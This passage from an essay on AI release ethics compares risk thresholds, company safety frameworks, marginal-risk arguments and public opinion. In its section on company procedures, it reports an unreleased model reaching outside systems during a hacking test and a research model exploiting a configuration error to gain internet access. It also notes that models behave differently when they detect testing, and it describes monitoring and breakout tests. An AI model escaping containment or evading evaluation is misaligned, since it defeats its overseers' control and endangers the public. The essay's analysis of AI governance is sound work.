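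The comparison with surgery makes this omission conspicuous, because nobody could refuse a launch the way a heart patient can refuse an operation. Häggström asks for the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population, though he doesn't insist on unanimity. Bostrom could reply, correctly, that people who need the treatments haven't consented to a delay either, but that is a reason to ask them and doesn't entitle a developer to decide for them.

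### Why the same rule gives opposite advice

All of the following limits come from comparing expected values. The last two rows change Bostrom's simplest model one assumption at a time.

| What the calculation includes | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's simplest model, launching now or never | 97% |
| Jones, 10% growth and half the death rate, γ = 2 | 29% |
| Jones, infinite consumption and no longer lives, γ = 2 | 7.1% |
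| Bostrom's lifespans, but a one-year wait removes the danger | 0.8% |
| The same one-year wait, counting 10¹⁶ future people | 1 in 160 million |

Two people who both maximise expected value and agree that a launch carries a 10 percent chance of extinction could therefore give opposite advice. One might favour launching because they expect superintelligence to end ageing and think there will be no later chance to launch. The other might oppose launching now because they expect superintelligence mainly to make people richer, or because they think another year of research would make it much safer.

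The effect of the estimated probability of disaster on the decision depends on the other inputs. In Bostrom's simplest model, estimates of 1 percent and 90 percent both lead to a decision to launch, and only people who think disaster almost certain, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, would refuse. In Jones's model with faster growth, no medical advances and γ at 2, the highest acceptable probability is 4.9 percent, almost exactly the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, so a small change in the estimate would reverse the decision.

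When people quote the 97 percent figure, the input they most often leave out is whether a safer launch would be possible later. Developers partly control this input, since they decide how much safety research to do during a delay. A developer who uses the figure to justify launching now would first have to show that waiting could not make the system much safer.

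## How AI companies decide whether to release a model

The companies that might launch such an AI test what a new model can do and, if it has certain dangerous abilities, add safeguards before releasing it. They do not decide by comparing a probability of extinction with a limit. Twelve companies published or updated documents describing such procedures in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Most of these procedures are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make parts of them law.

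### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which a company must take further precautions. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed that AI companies adopt risk thresholds, which other industries had long used. In one of its examples, the chance that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points, with X and Y left unspecified.

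A capability threshold does not account for who can use a model, how many people want to misuse it or how well society can defend itself, all of which affect how dangerous a given ability is. But it is easier to apply than a threshold based on risk, because a company can test whether a model gives correct laboratory instructions but cannot measure the chance of an attack that has never happened.

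Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. Suppose a company's limit is an extra 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills a thousand people, and analysts expect ten groups a year to attempt one. A model that only explains textbook biology might give each group an extra 1 in 1,000,000 chance of success, or about 1 in 100,000 in total, which is within the limit. A model that can also work out why an experiment failed might give each group an extra 1 in 1,000 chance, or about 1 in 100 in total, which exceeds the limit. The company would then set its capability threshold at the ability to diagnose failed experiments.

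A company that has just built an expensive model has a strong incentive to judge its risk acceptable, however high it is. Setting a risk threshold in advance prevents the company from choosing one to fit the model, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low risk estimate. Because these estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want thresholds to inform decisions for now but not determine them. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the thresholds.

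Companies have mostly based release decisions on a model's capabilities. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but the wording let them define those thresholds by what a model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that capability thresholds were still the usual practice. Meanwhile, researchers have built numerical models of some dangers, including nine for cyberattacks.

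### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Other industries do have numbers, which Koessler and colleagues collected:

| Field | Limit |
|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing: at most 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| UK nuclear power | A member of the public's risk of death, per year a plant operates: unacceptable above 1 in 10,000, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
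| Accidents that kill 1,000 people, in various industries and countries | Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 billion per year |

Regulators seem to have copied many of these figures from one another. Maritime regulators, however, worked out how much benefit an activity must bring for each death it causes, using a ratio from aviation and measuring benefits by company revenue. This method would work badly for AI because much of the value of a scientific discovery never becomes anyone's revenue.

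If a risk falls between the two British nuclear limits, the operator must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The standard case falls between the limits if we treat each person's 1 in 100,000 risk as an annual risk. Waiting would prevent 80,000 expected deaths but allow 200,000 that release would have prevented, so its harm is 2.5 times its benefit. If a ratio of 2.5 is not gross disproportion, the developer has to wait. The British rule therefore has the same effect as giving more weight to deaths the developer causes than to deaths it fails to prevent.

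Many regulators set one limit for each individual's risk and another for accidents that kill many people at once. The limits on large accidents are much harder to meet. Even the most lenient limit in the table allows only a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing 1,000 people. The release in the standard case has ten times that chance of killing 8 billion.

### OpenAI's staged reviews

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protection. The company's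 leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

A company may still release a model that reaches a threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The rating meant OpenAI needed stronger safeguards before releasing Astra.

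By then OpenAI was already revising its rules. In July, an unreleased model had reached outside systems during an internal test of its hacking skills, in an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited this incident and the early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, and began preparing a new version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

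In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a process with three stages. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarises what happens at each:

1. *Research*: OpenAI trains the model in an isolated environment without live internet access, and has teams of its own models try to break out. Monitors track everything its most capable research models do, and staff can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of ordering a halt.
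2. *Use by employees*: Before employees can use the model with internet access, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors would catch unsafe actions.
3. *Public release*: OpenAI runs more safety tests and examines any alerts from the second stage. Outside parties test the most capable models and their protections against misuse.

These reviews have delayed at least one model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, which needed more time to meet the safety standards. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

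OpenAI has also begun to introduce safety cases, the structured arguments that a developer could use to meet a burden of proof. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. A safety case is more informative than a list of test results because the company has to explain why the results show that the system is safe.

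OpenAI's procedure limits risk without giving a maximum probability. "Sufficiently minimized" could mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe or a 1 in a billion chance, and the company's own leaders decide which after they have seen the results. OpenAI also reserves the option to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

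### Anthropic's risk reports

In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company loosened this rule when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that a developer who pauses alone may leave less careful ones in the lead.

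The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the second set of measures unilaterally.

| Ability of the AI | Anthropic's own plan | What every developer should show |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly helps people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Filters against misuse, access controls, security measures and constant testing of the filters | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
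| Replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | The same protections for more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers | The same, even for well-funded groups |
| Could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Reports on the AI's abilities, behaviour and monitoring | The AI will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automates AI research | Logs of all critical development work, security projects, tests of the AI's behaviour and externally reviewed reports | No user, employee or AI is likely to cause a catastrophe |

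A model crosses the last threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. Anthropic also considers the threshold crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the speed would fit two years' progress into one, for an 81-fold gain. Both criteria concern what AI can do or how fast it is improving, so they still do not limit the probability of a disaster.

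Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each danger, the report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If the decision depends heavily on the claim that other developers' systems would pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

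Outsiders have less power over a release. Anthropic has to commission an external review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the automation threshold and leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk. The reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot block a release. The regular report does not have to come before a release, but Anthropic promises a separate risk analysis when it deploys a significantly more capable model between reports.

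Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model in only two situations:

- *It is clearly ahead*: If no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- *All its competitors are careful*: If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

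In other situations it says it would "strongly consider" pausing, so the firm limit on risk applies only when competitors are far behind or have strong safety measures themselves.

For most releases, Anthropic's rule is to weigh benefits against risks and give reasons for the result. This resembles an expected value rule, but the policy doesn't specify how much benefit justifies a given risk. In the standard case, Anthropic's executives could approve the release because it saves 120,000 more lives on average, or refuse it because everyone could die. Either decision would comply with the policy if they explained it.

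### Google DeepMind and the European duty to give reasons

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, like the policies of its two rivals, relies on capability thresholds. To help decide which capabilities matter, the company uses risk models, which trace the steps from a capability to a harm. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the 2025 version also includes safety cases, but only for some risks. In practice, the framework limits dangerous capability and requires the company to give reasons when a model approaches or crosses the limit.

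The European Union has made giving reasons a more general requirement. Its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, a developer has to assess each model against criteria for acceptable risk, and then state in a report on the model why it is proceeding. The developer must also leave a safety margin for three kinds of error:

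- The model may become more capable after the assessment.
- The tests may fail to bring out everything it can do.
- The safeguards may not work, for instance because users find a way round them.

Under the code, a developer can express its estimate of risk as a word such as "moderate", a grid of likelihood against severity, or a probability distribution. If the risk is still unacceptable after adding safeguards, the developer should add more, hold the model back or withdraw it from the market. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the code and a similar Californian law.

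The code combines a limit on risk with a duty to give reasons, and the reasons matter more because no public authority has set the limit. But the reasons need not be moral ones, so a developer could apparently justify proceeding by writing that its model stayed below the company's own capability threshold by a suitable margin. Van de Poel's test of explicability would also require the company to explain why it thinks it may impose the remaining risk on other people.

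### What the procedures leave open

The largest gap in companies' rules concerns a model's total risk. Companies usually judge each danger separately, and Ziosi and colleagues find that they rarely explain how to combine the results, or whether one unacceptable risk makes the whole model unacceptable. American regulators once treated rocket launches similarly, with separate limits of 30 in a million for flying debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million on the combined risk, which hardly changed the overall strictness.

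Another problem is what to compare a model with. Some developers measure how much risk a model adds, but they use different baselines, including human performance, competitors' systems and their own previous model. If a developer allows each model to be 10 percent riskier than the last, the twentieth new model can be 6.7 times as risky as the original, even though no single increase looked large. A fixed limit on total risk would catch this gradual increase.

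The same threshold can also lead to different actions at different companies. Meta treats some thresholds as reasons to stop development or release, while OpenAI and Anthropic treat them mainly as reasons to add safeguards. Many companies omit the safety margins that the European code requires. Those margins are becoming more important because models increasingly behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before deployment.

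Outsiders know least about how companies decide to use new models internally. Ziosi and colleagues cite researchers who suspect that many companies have no real procedure for this. OpenAI's second stage partly addresses this problem. An unreleased model with access to a company's systems could also endanger the public, so a procedure that begins only at public release would start too late.

### Fixing the failure rate before the tests

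Kent wanted society to set the acceptable risk from particle colliders before physicists calculated the actual risk. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes something similar for AI. First, a public authority sets an acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of conditions in which the system has to meet it. Testers then calculate an upper limit on the system's actual failure rate. The system passes if that limit is no higher than δ.

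The order matters because choosing δ is a moral and political decision, while measuring the failure rate is a technical task. When a company does both at once, nobody can tell whether it called a system safe because the risk was low or because it was willing to accept a high risk.

Testing alone can rarely confirm a very small δ. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 100,000 trials, testers need about 300,000 trials without a failure. Confirming aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours in the same way would take 3 billion hours of flight without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

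Levy and Perl use a statistical shortcut to estimate how often a system would fail. To test an automatic braking system, for example, testers would make many slightly altered copies of a road image and record how confident the system is in its highest-rated wrong answer for each. If these scores follow a bell curve, the testers can calculate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the sample. On networks small enough for researchers to count every failure, the method was accurate to within 1 percent.

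This second stage would be hard to apply to a catastrophe. The calculation depends on the extreme end of the bell curve, where there is little or no data, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always follow such a curve. The method also excludes deliberate attacks, which account for much of the danger from a model that can help make weapons. Finally, testers cannot run 300,000 trials to see how often a release ends in extinction, as they could to count wrong answers about a road. The first stage avoids these problems, because an authority could set an acceptable chance of catastrophe now and require developers to argue that they meet it, using whatever evidence they have.

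### The rule behind each procedure

The procedures can be compared by applying them to the standard case.

| Procedure | Decision rule | Who sets the standard | May the developer release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation and nuclear power | Limit on risk | Regulators | Not under the limits for accidents that kill many people |
| OpenAI | Limit on risk, with some comparison with competitors | Company leadership | If leadership thinks the safeguards have reduced the risk enough |
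| Anthropic | Weighing of benefits, duty to give reasons, comparison with competitors | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust | If they judge that the benefits justify the risk |
| Google DeepMind | Limit on capability, with a duty to give reasons for some risks | The company | Depends on the system's abilities and safeguards |
| European code | Limit on risk, duty to give reasons | Largely the developer | If the risk meets the developer's criteria with a safety margin |
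| Levy and Perl | Limit on risk | A public authority, before testing | Only if the authority accepts a risk of at least 1 in 100,000 |

None of the companies' procedures requires the consent of the people at risk or compares what each person stands to gain and lose. A public authority could do both better when it sets a limit. Koessler and colleagues note that the American nuclear regulator consulted the public about its safety goals, and that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, where people are especially vulnerable.

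## Whether developers' reasons justify their releases

Whoever approves a release under a company's procedure still needs reasons for it. Developers usually give three: AI's benefits are large, others would build it anyway, and a careful developer at the front makes AI safer. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gives all three in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues against stopping AI development because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", because the benefits are great, and because he believes companies can build AI safely.

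A reason passes the test of explicability only if it accounts for what the company actually did, including when it released a model and what it held back. To meet the test of justifiability to each, the company must also be able to defend the decision to a person who bears the risk.

### The benefits are large

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, lists scientific discovery, new businesses, treatments for diseases and national security among AI's benefits, and calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects that most people could live more meaningful lives than most can today. Anthropic likewise predicts "transformative benefits". To justify a particular release, the argument needs four premises:

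1. Advanced AI will bring very large benefits.
2. This release will bring a substantial part of them, sooner than waiting would.
3. That part outweighs the risk the release imposes.
4. A developer may impose a risk on other people if the benefits outweigh it.

The companies' statements mostly support the first premise, but a decision about timing depends on the second and third, because releasing one more model this month cures no diseases, even though AI in general could cure many.

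Two recent decisions by Anthropic show that benefits are not the only consideration, since large benefits count against any delay. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

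In the standard case, delaying the release by six weeks would result in about 23,000 deaths. By expected value, the delay would be justified if it reduced the 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe by at least 29 percent. A developer that cites benefits to explain a release date should be able to make this comparison and say why more safety work would not reduce the risk enough to justify the delay.

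Developers may choose many release dates mainly for commercial reasons. Häggström lists short-term market incentives among the likely causes of developers' behaviour, along with a company culture of believing "we can handle it", but warns that explaining the behaviour does not excuse it. A release timed only to win customers would fail the explicability test.

A developer could defend the benefits argument to a patient the release would save. A healthy person could ask how many such patients there are, and whether the company could supply their treatment without releasing the whole system. Whether the benefits justify the release also depends on the size of the risk. By the US Transportation Department's figure, $142 would compensate each person for a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, but a 1 percent chance would require a benefit worth $142,000 to each person, including those who never use AI.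 Bostrom's calculation produces benefits that large, but only if superintelligence greatly extends nearly everyone's life and a safer launch would not soon be possible.

### Others would build it anyway

Häggström quotes Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible". In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. OpenAI has also argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

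These observations support an argument from marginal risk, the risk one actor adds to what would exist anyway because of other actors:

1. Other developers will release dangerous systems whatever this developer does.
2. This developer's release therefore adds little to the total risk.
3. A developer has to justify only the risk it adds.
4. The benefits of its release outweigh that addition.

Suppose five developers each plan a release with an independent 1 percent chance of killing everyone. If four go ahead, the total risk is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.94 percent. If the fifth joins them, it is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.90 percent. The fifth developer has added 0.96 percentage points, nearly as much as if it had been the only one. That is about 77 million expected deaths, so the second premise is false here. The addition disappears only if the risks are connected or another company would step in:

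| Situation | Total risk if the fifth stays out | Total risk if it releases | Added by the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | 3.94% | 4.90% | 0.96 points |
| A 1% chance of a flaw that all five systems share | 1% | 1% | Nothing |
| An equally risky rival would take the fifth's place | 4.90% | 4.90% | Nothing |

Real systems probably fall somewhere between the first two rows, since developers use similar methods.

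A developer can also add little risk because disaster is already likely. Suppose each of three developers has an 80 percent chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 90 percent chance of doing so. If it doesn't, it prevents the others from causing a disaster. The total risk is 86.4 percent with two developers and 89.3 percent with three, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points. A single developer with no competitors would have created a risk of 72 percent.

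There is a good case for the third premise, that developers answer only for the risk they add. Someone who maximises expected value compares releasing with waiting, and a risk that exists either way doesn't affect the comparison. If each of the five developers had to answer for the full 4.90 percent risk, they would together answer for 24.5 percent, five times the actual risk. A developer whose system added only a one-in-a-billion risk would also have to justify the recklessness of the other four.

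A developer that counts only its marginal risk must also count only its marginal benefit. If a rival would release a similar system a month later, releasing now in the standard case saves about 17,000 people instead of 200,000. An expected-value rule would then justify adding a risk of at most 1 in 480,000.

Critics of marginal-risk reasoning object that people would not accept it elsewhere. If a laboratory's poor security gave it a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic, the existence of an equally careless laboratory would not excuse it. Critics also argue that with only about three to ten frontier developers, each one's share of the risk would still be unacceptable, since even a tenth of a 5 percent risk is 40 million expected deaths. Small risks also accumulate. If the five developers each made one release a year with a 1 percent risk, the total risk would reach 22 percent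 after five years.

### When every developer says the same

All five developers can use the argument at once. Suppose their systems may share the flaw in the table, and each release would save 1 million people whom the others wouldn't. Each developer expects the other four to release their systems, concludes that its own release adds no risk, and goes ahead. Together, the five releases save 5 million people but cause 80 million expected deaths. Each developer has correctly calculated the effect of its own release, but it would have been far better if all five had stopped.

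A developer in this example would wait if it expected the others to wait, because releasing would then cause 80 million expected deaths to save 1 million people. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a situation in which everyone does best if all cooperate, but each party has reason to cooperate only if it expects the others to. Developers who expect their rivals to release will release too, which makes the expectation correct. If they could verify that their rivals were waiting, the argument from marginal risk would no longer apply.

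Some developers are asking for this kind of assurance. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. OpenAI has proposed shared limits on superintelligence, and Amodei has proposed legislation with a speed limit. A developer that justifies its releases by what its rivals will do should be working hard to change its rivals' behavior.

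The argument fits how short recent pauses have been (OpenAI's in September 2026 lasted 11 or 12 days), but it doesn't explain why companies pause at all. A developer convinced that its own conduct made no difference would have no reason to lose ground to its rivals to protect the public.

A developer's claim that a person would have faced the danger anyway is mostly false if the risks are independent, but true of each developer taken separately if all the systems share a flaw. In the shared-flaw case, ex ante contractualism gives the person no complaint against any one developer, but does give them a complaint against the five together about a 1 percent chance of death. Scanlon's test can take account of this because it applies to principles. People could reasonably reject a principle that allows anyone to contribute to a danger whenever others would create it anyway, since they would be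 safer if developers first had to seek an agreement to stop. A developer's defence is stronger if it has seriously tried to reach such an agreement and its rivals have refused.

### A careful developer at the front

Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how developers train, test and guard their models, and that Anthropic can "reduce the overall risk from AI" for the whole industry. The argument is:

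1. Someone will build powerful AI.
2. How dangerous it is depends heavily on how developers build it.
3. A careful developer near the front can make the others more careful.
4. It could not have as much influence without building frontier models itself.
5. Its influence reduces the risk by more than its own models add.

In what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Good practices also attract staff, and he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that a leading company has more influence but also speeds up the whole field.

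In the example of five developers, the fifth developer's release adds about 1 percentage point to the total risk. To offset that, its influence would have to cut the risk from each of the other four by about a quarter, from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. If its presence also made the others hurry, it would have to reduce their risk further. The argument for its release is easier to make if a worse company would otherwise take its place. If that company carried a 2 percent risk, the total would be 5.86 percent instead of 4.90 percent.

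Nobody can observe what the industry would have been like without Anthropic, so evidence for the fifth premise is hard to find. Amodei thinks the company's record supports its strategy, but his account of recruits shows only that rivals take an interest in its practices, not how much safer they become. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The industry's history is another reason for doubt. By Häggström's account, distrust of DeepMind helped lead to OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI led to Anthropic and xAI. So several founders have believed that the world needed their own, more responsible company, and each time they added another competitor.

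This reason explains recent decisions better than the other two. A company that wants to set an example of caution would delay training to improve security, as Anthropic did. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore. However, the reason fits almost any decision, since a release keeps the company at the front and a pause shows its caution. It would explain more if the company said in advance which findings would make it stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that building AI safely was impossible, but that statement doesn't specify what evidence would persuade it.

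If the argument is sound, it is the easiest of the three to defend to someone at risk, because that person is safer than if the company did not exist. But the person could still ask why the company doesn't set a safer example by releasing later or staying slightly behind the leaders. Amodei himself says the Race to the Top works to some extent for companies that are not in the lead. The person would also have to trust the company's judgement of its own influence.

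### Overwhelming evidence of net benefit

William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning, thinks good intentions and plausible arguments are not enough. Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, proposes that nobody should impose significant risks on others "without overwhelming evidence of net benefit". He worries that people who simply choose whatever they expect to have the best consequences will overlook errors in their picture of the world and biases in their own thinking. He therefore asks for a written case that

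- includes the costs and risks to the rest of society;
- examines benefits as rigorously as risks;
- shows benefits well above the costs;
- has passed a review by independent parties.

Saunders would not accept a release whose benefits were only 1.1 times its costs. He might accept one whose benefits were ten times its costs, if the developer is confident that its calculations are not wrong by a factor of ten. In the standard case, the 200,000 lives saved are only 2.5 times the 80,000 expected deaths, so the developer should wait. The chance of catastrophe would have to fall to 1 in 400,000 for the ratio to reach ten. Counting deaths caused ten times as heavily as deaths not prevented would give the same limit, but Saunders's margin protects against mistakes and would apply even if the two kinds of death were equally bad.

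With real AI systems, a factor of ten may not be enough. Researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ by far more than that, so few developers could rule out a tenfold error.

Saunders also ranks the evidence a developer might offer. The best would be a mathematical proof of safety, which he considers impossible for AI. Next come a theory precise enough to calculate the risk, then a safety case that scientists broadly accept, combined with testing, and then extensive tests that try and fail to reveal dangerous abilities. He considers it "unacceptably perilous" to patch a dangerous behaviour without understanding its cause, because the system may have any number of similar problems. The weakest evidence is "vibes", the impression that a system is probably safe because nobody has yet seen it do anything dangerous.

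Current practice partly meets this standard. OpenAI still treats full safety cases as an aspiration, but it has begun to involve outside reviewers. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how four organisations, including the evaluator METR, will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This provides some of the independent review that Saunders wants, although he would also like people without a financial interest to take part in the decision itself.

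His principle favours inaction, which in the standard case means 200,000 deaths. He accepts this on the grounds that some failures are unrecoverable. That is a good reason to demand a wide margin when the danger is extinction, but not when society could survive the failure and learn from it.

### The dispute over utilitarian influence

Some critics object to the people behind developers' stated reasons. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that too many people in AI companies favour total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing. If AIs could be conscious and much happier than humans, this view might imply that we should give them nearly all resources, or even replace humanity with them. The essay calls the influence of utilitarians an "insider threat" and suggests that the US government might one day block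 it.

It offers three kinds of evidence. The first is personal ties between senior staff at Anthropic and founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The second is an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and another 5 percent because they think AI will be fitter for survival. The third is quotations from philosophers, including from a paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom that discusses a future in which AIs receive 99.99 percent of resources and humans 0.01 percent.

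None of this shows that utilitarians have made a company's releases more dangerous. A marriage or a shared house is weak evidence of anyone's moral theory, and many people support effective altruism without being utilitarians. Critch's figures are one person's estimates, and someone can think AI will be morally superior without believing in maximising wellbeing. AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. Its central claim is a prediction that utilitarians would probably side against humanity if forced to choose.

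The prediction has some basis, but it depends on further assumptions. Suppose a utilitarian in the standard case counts 10¹⁶ future people and thinks happy AIs might replace them after an extinction. If those AIs would be exactly as valuable as the people, the utilitarian would favour release only if more than 99.999 percent sure that the AIs would come to exist. If the AIs would be ten times as valuable, just over 10 percent confidence would be enough. Yet in a future divided as Shulman and Bostrom describe, removing humans would free only another 0.01 percent of resources, so a utilitarian would have little to gain by risking everything.

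The best reply to the essay is that a decision should be judged by its reasons, whoever makes it. A utilitarian's evidence that a safeguard works is as good as anyone else's. Replacing utilitarians might not make releases safer either, because when 200,000 known patients could be saved, ex ante contractualism permits a far greater risk of extinction than expected value does. The essay recommends Eigenism, which has people give more weight to the wellbeing of those they are closely connected with. A developer who applied Eigenism to a release could give less weight to strangers on the other side of the world, even though they would be just as exposed to a catastrophe.

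Decision-makers' moral views matter where the rules leave them discretion, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules do. Those views could affect a decision without appearing in the published reasons. The remedy is to reduce that discretion by requiring detailed reasons, outside review and limits that a public authority sets in advance. These measures would restrain reckless decision-makers whether they were motivated by utilitarianism or profit, and wouldn't require a government to test anyone's moral beliefs.

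AI Frontiers makes a stronger argument when it says that a small group should not gamble with everyone's future. That objection would hold even if the group's moral theory were correct.

### What the public says

In polls, Americans have fairly clearly favored more caution about AI. In a late September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76 percent thought it was developing too fast, as did 54 percent of Republicans. About eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The argument that someone else would build the technology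 first may therefore persuade the public less than it persuades developers.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the same month, asked more directly about danger and trust:

| Finding | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% |
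| Support independent safety standards even if they slow AI development | 86% |
| Oppose such standards | 9% |

The third finding is the most relevant to how companies decide, because it concerns a rule that would take part of the decision away from them. The second is a problem for any argument that relies on the public accepting a company's claim to be careful.

Small changes in a survey question can produce quite different answers. In 2025, just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe, according to *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. When Quinnipiac University offered four options, only 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47 percent preferred to slow down. Many Americans also expect large benefits from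 AI, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

These polls are good evidence against a developer's claim that the public would happily accept the risks if asked. They can't show that people have consented to a particular release, or refused it. Nobody asked the respondents whether they would accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction to save 200,000 lives. The respondents were also all American, while the risk would fall on the whole world. Even if 86 percent of people worldwide accepted a release, more than a billion would not have accepted it.

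In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* said that people around the world should "democratically decide" on the limits for AI systems. The company added that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.
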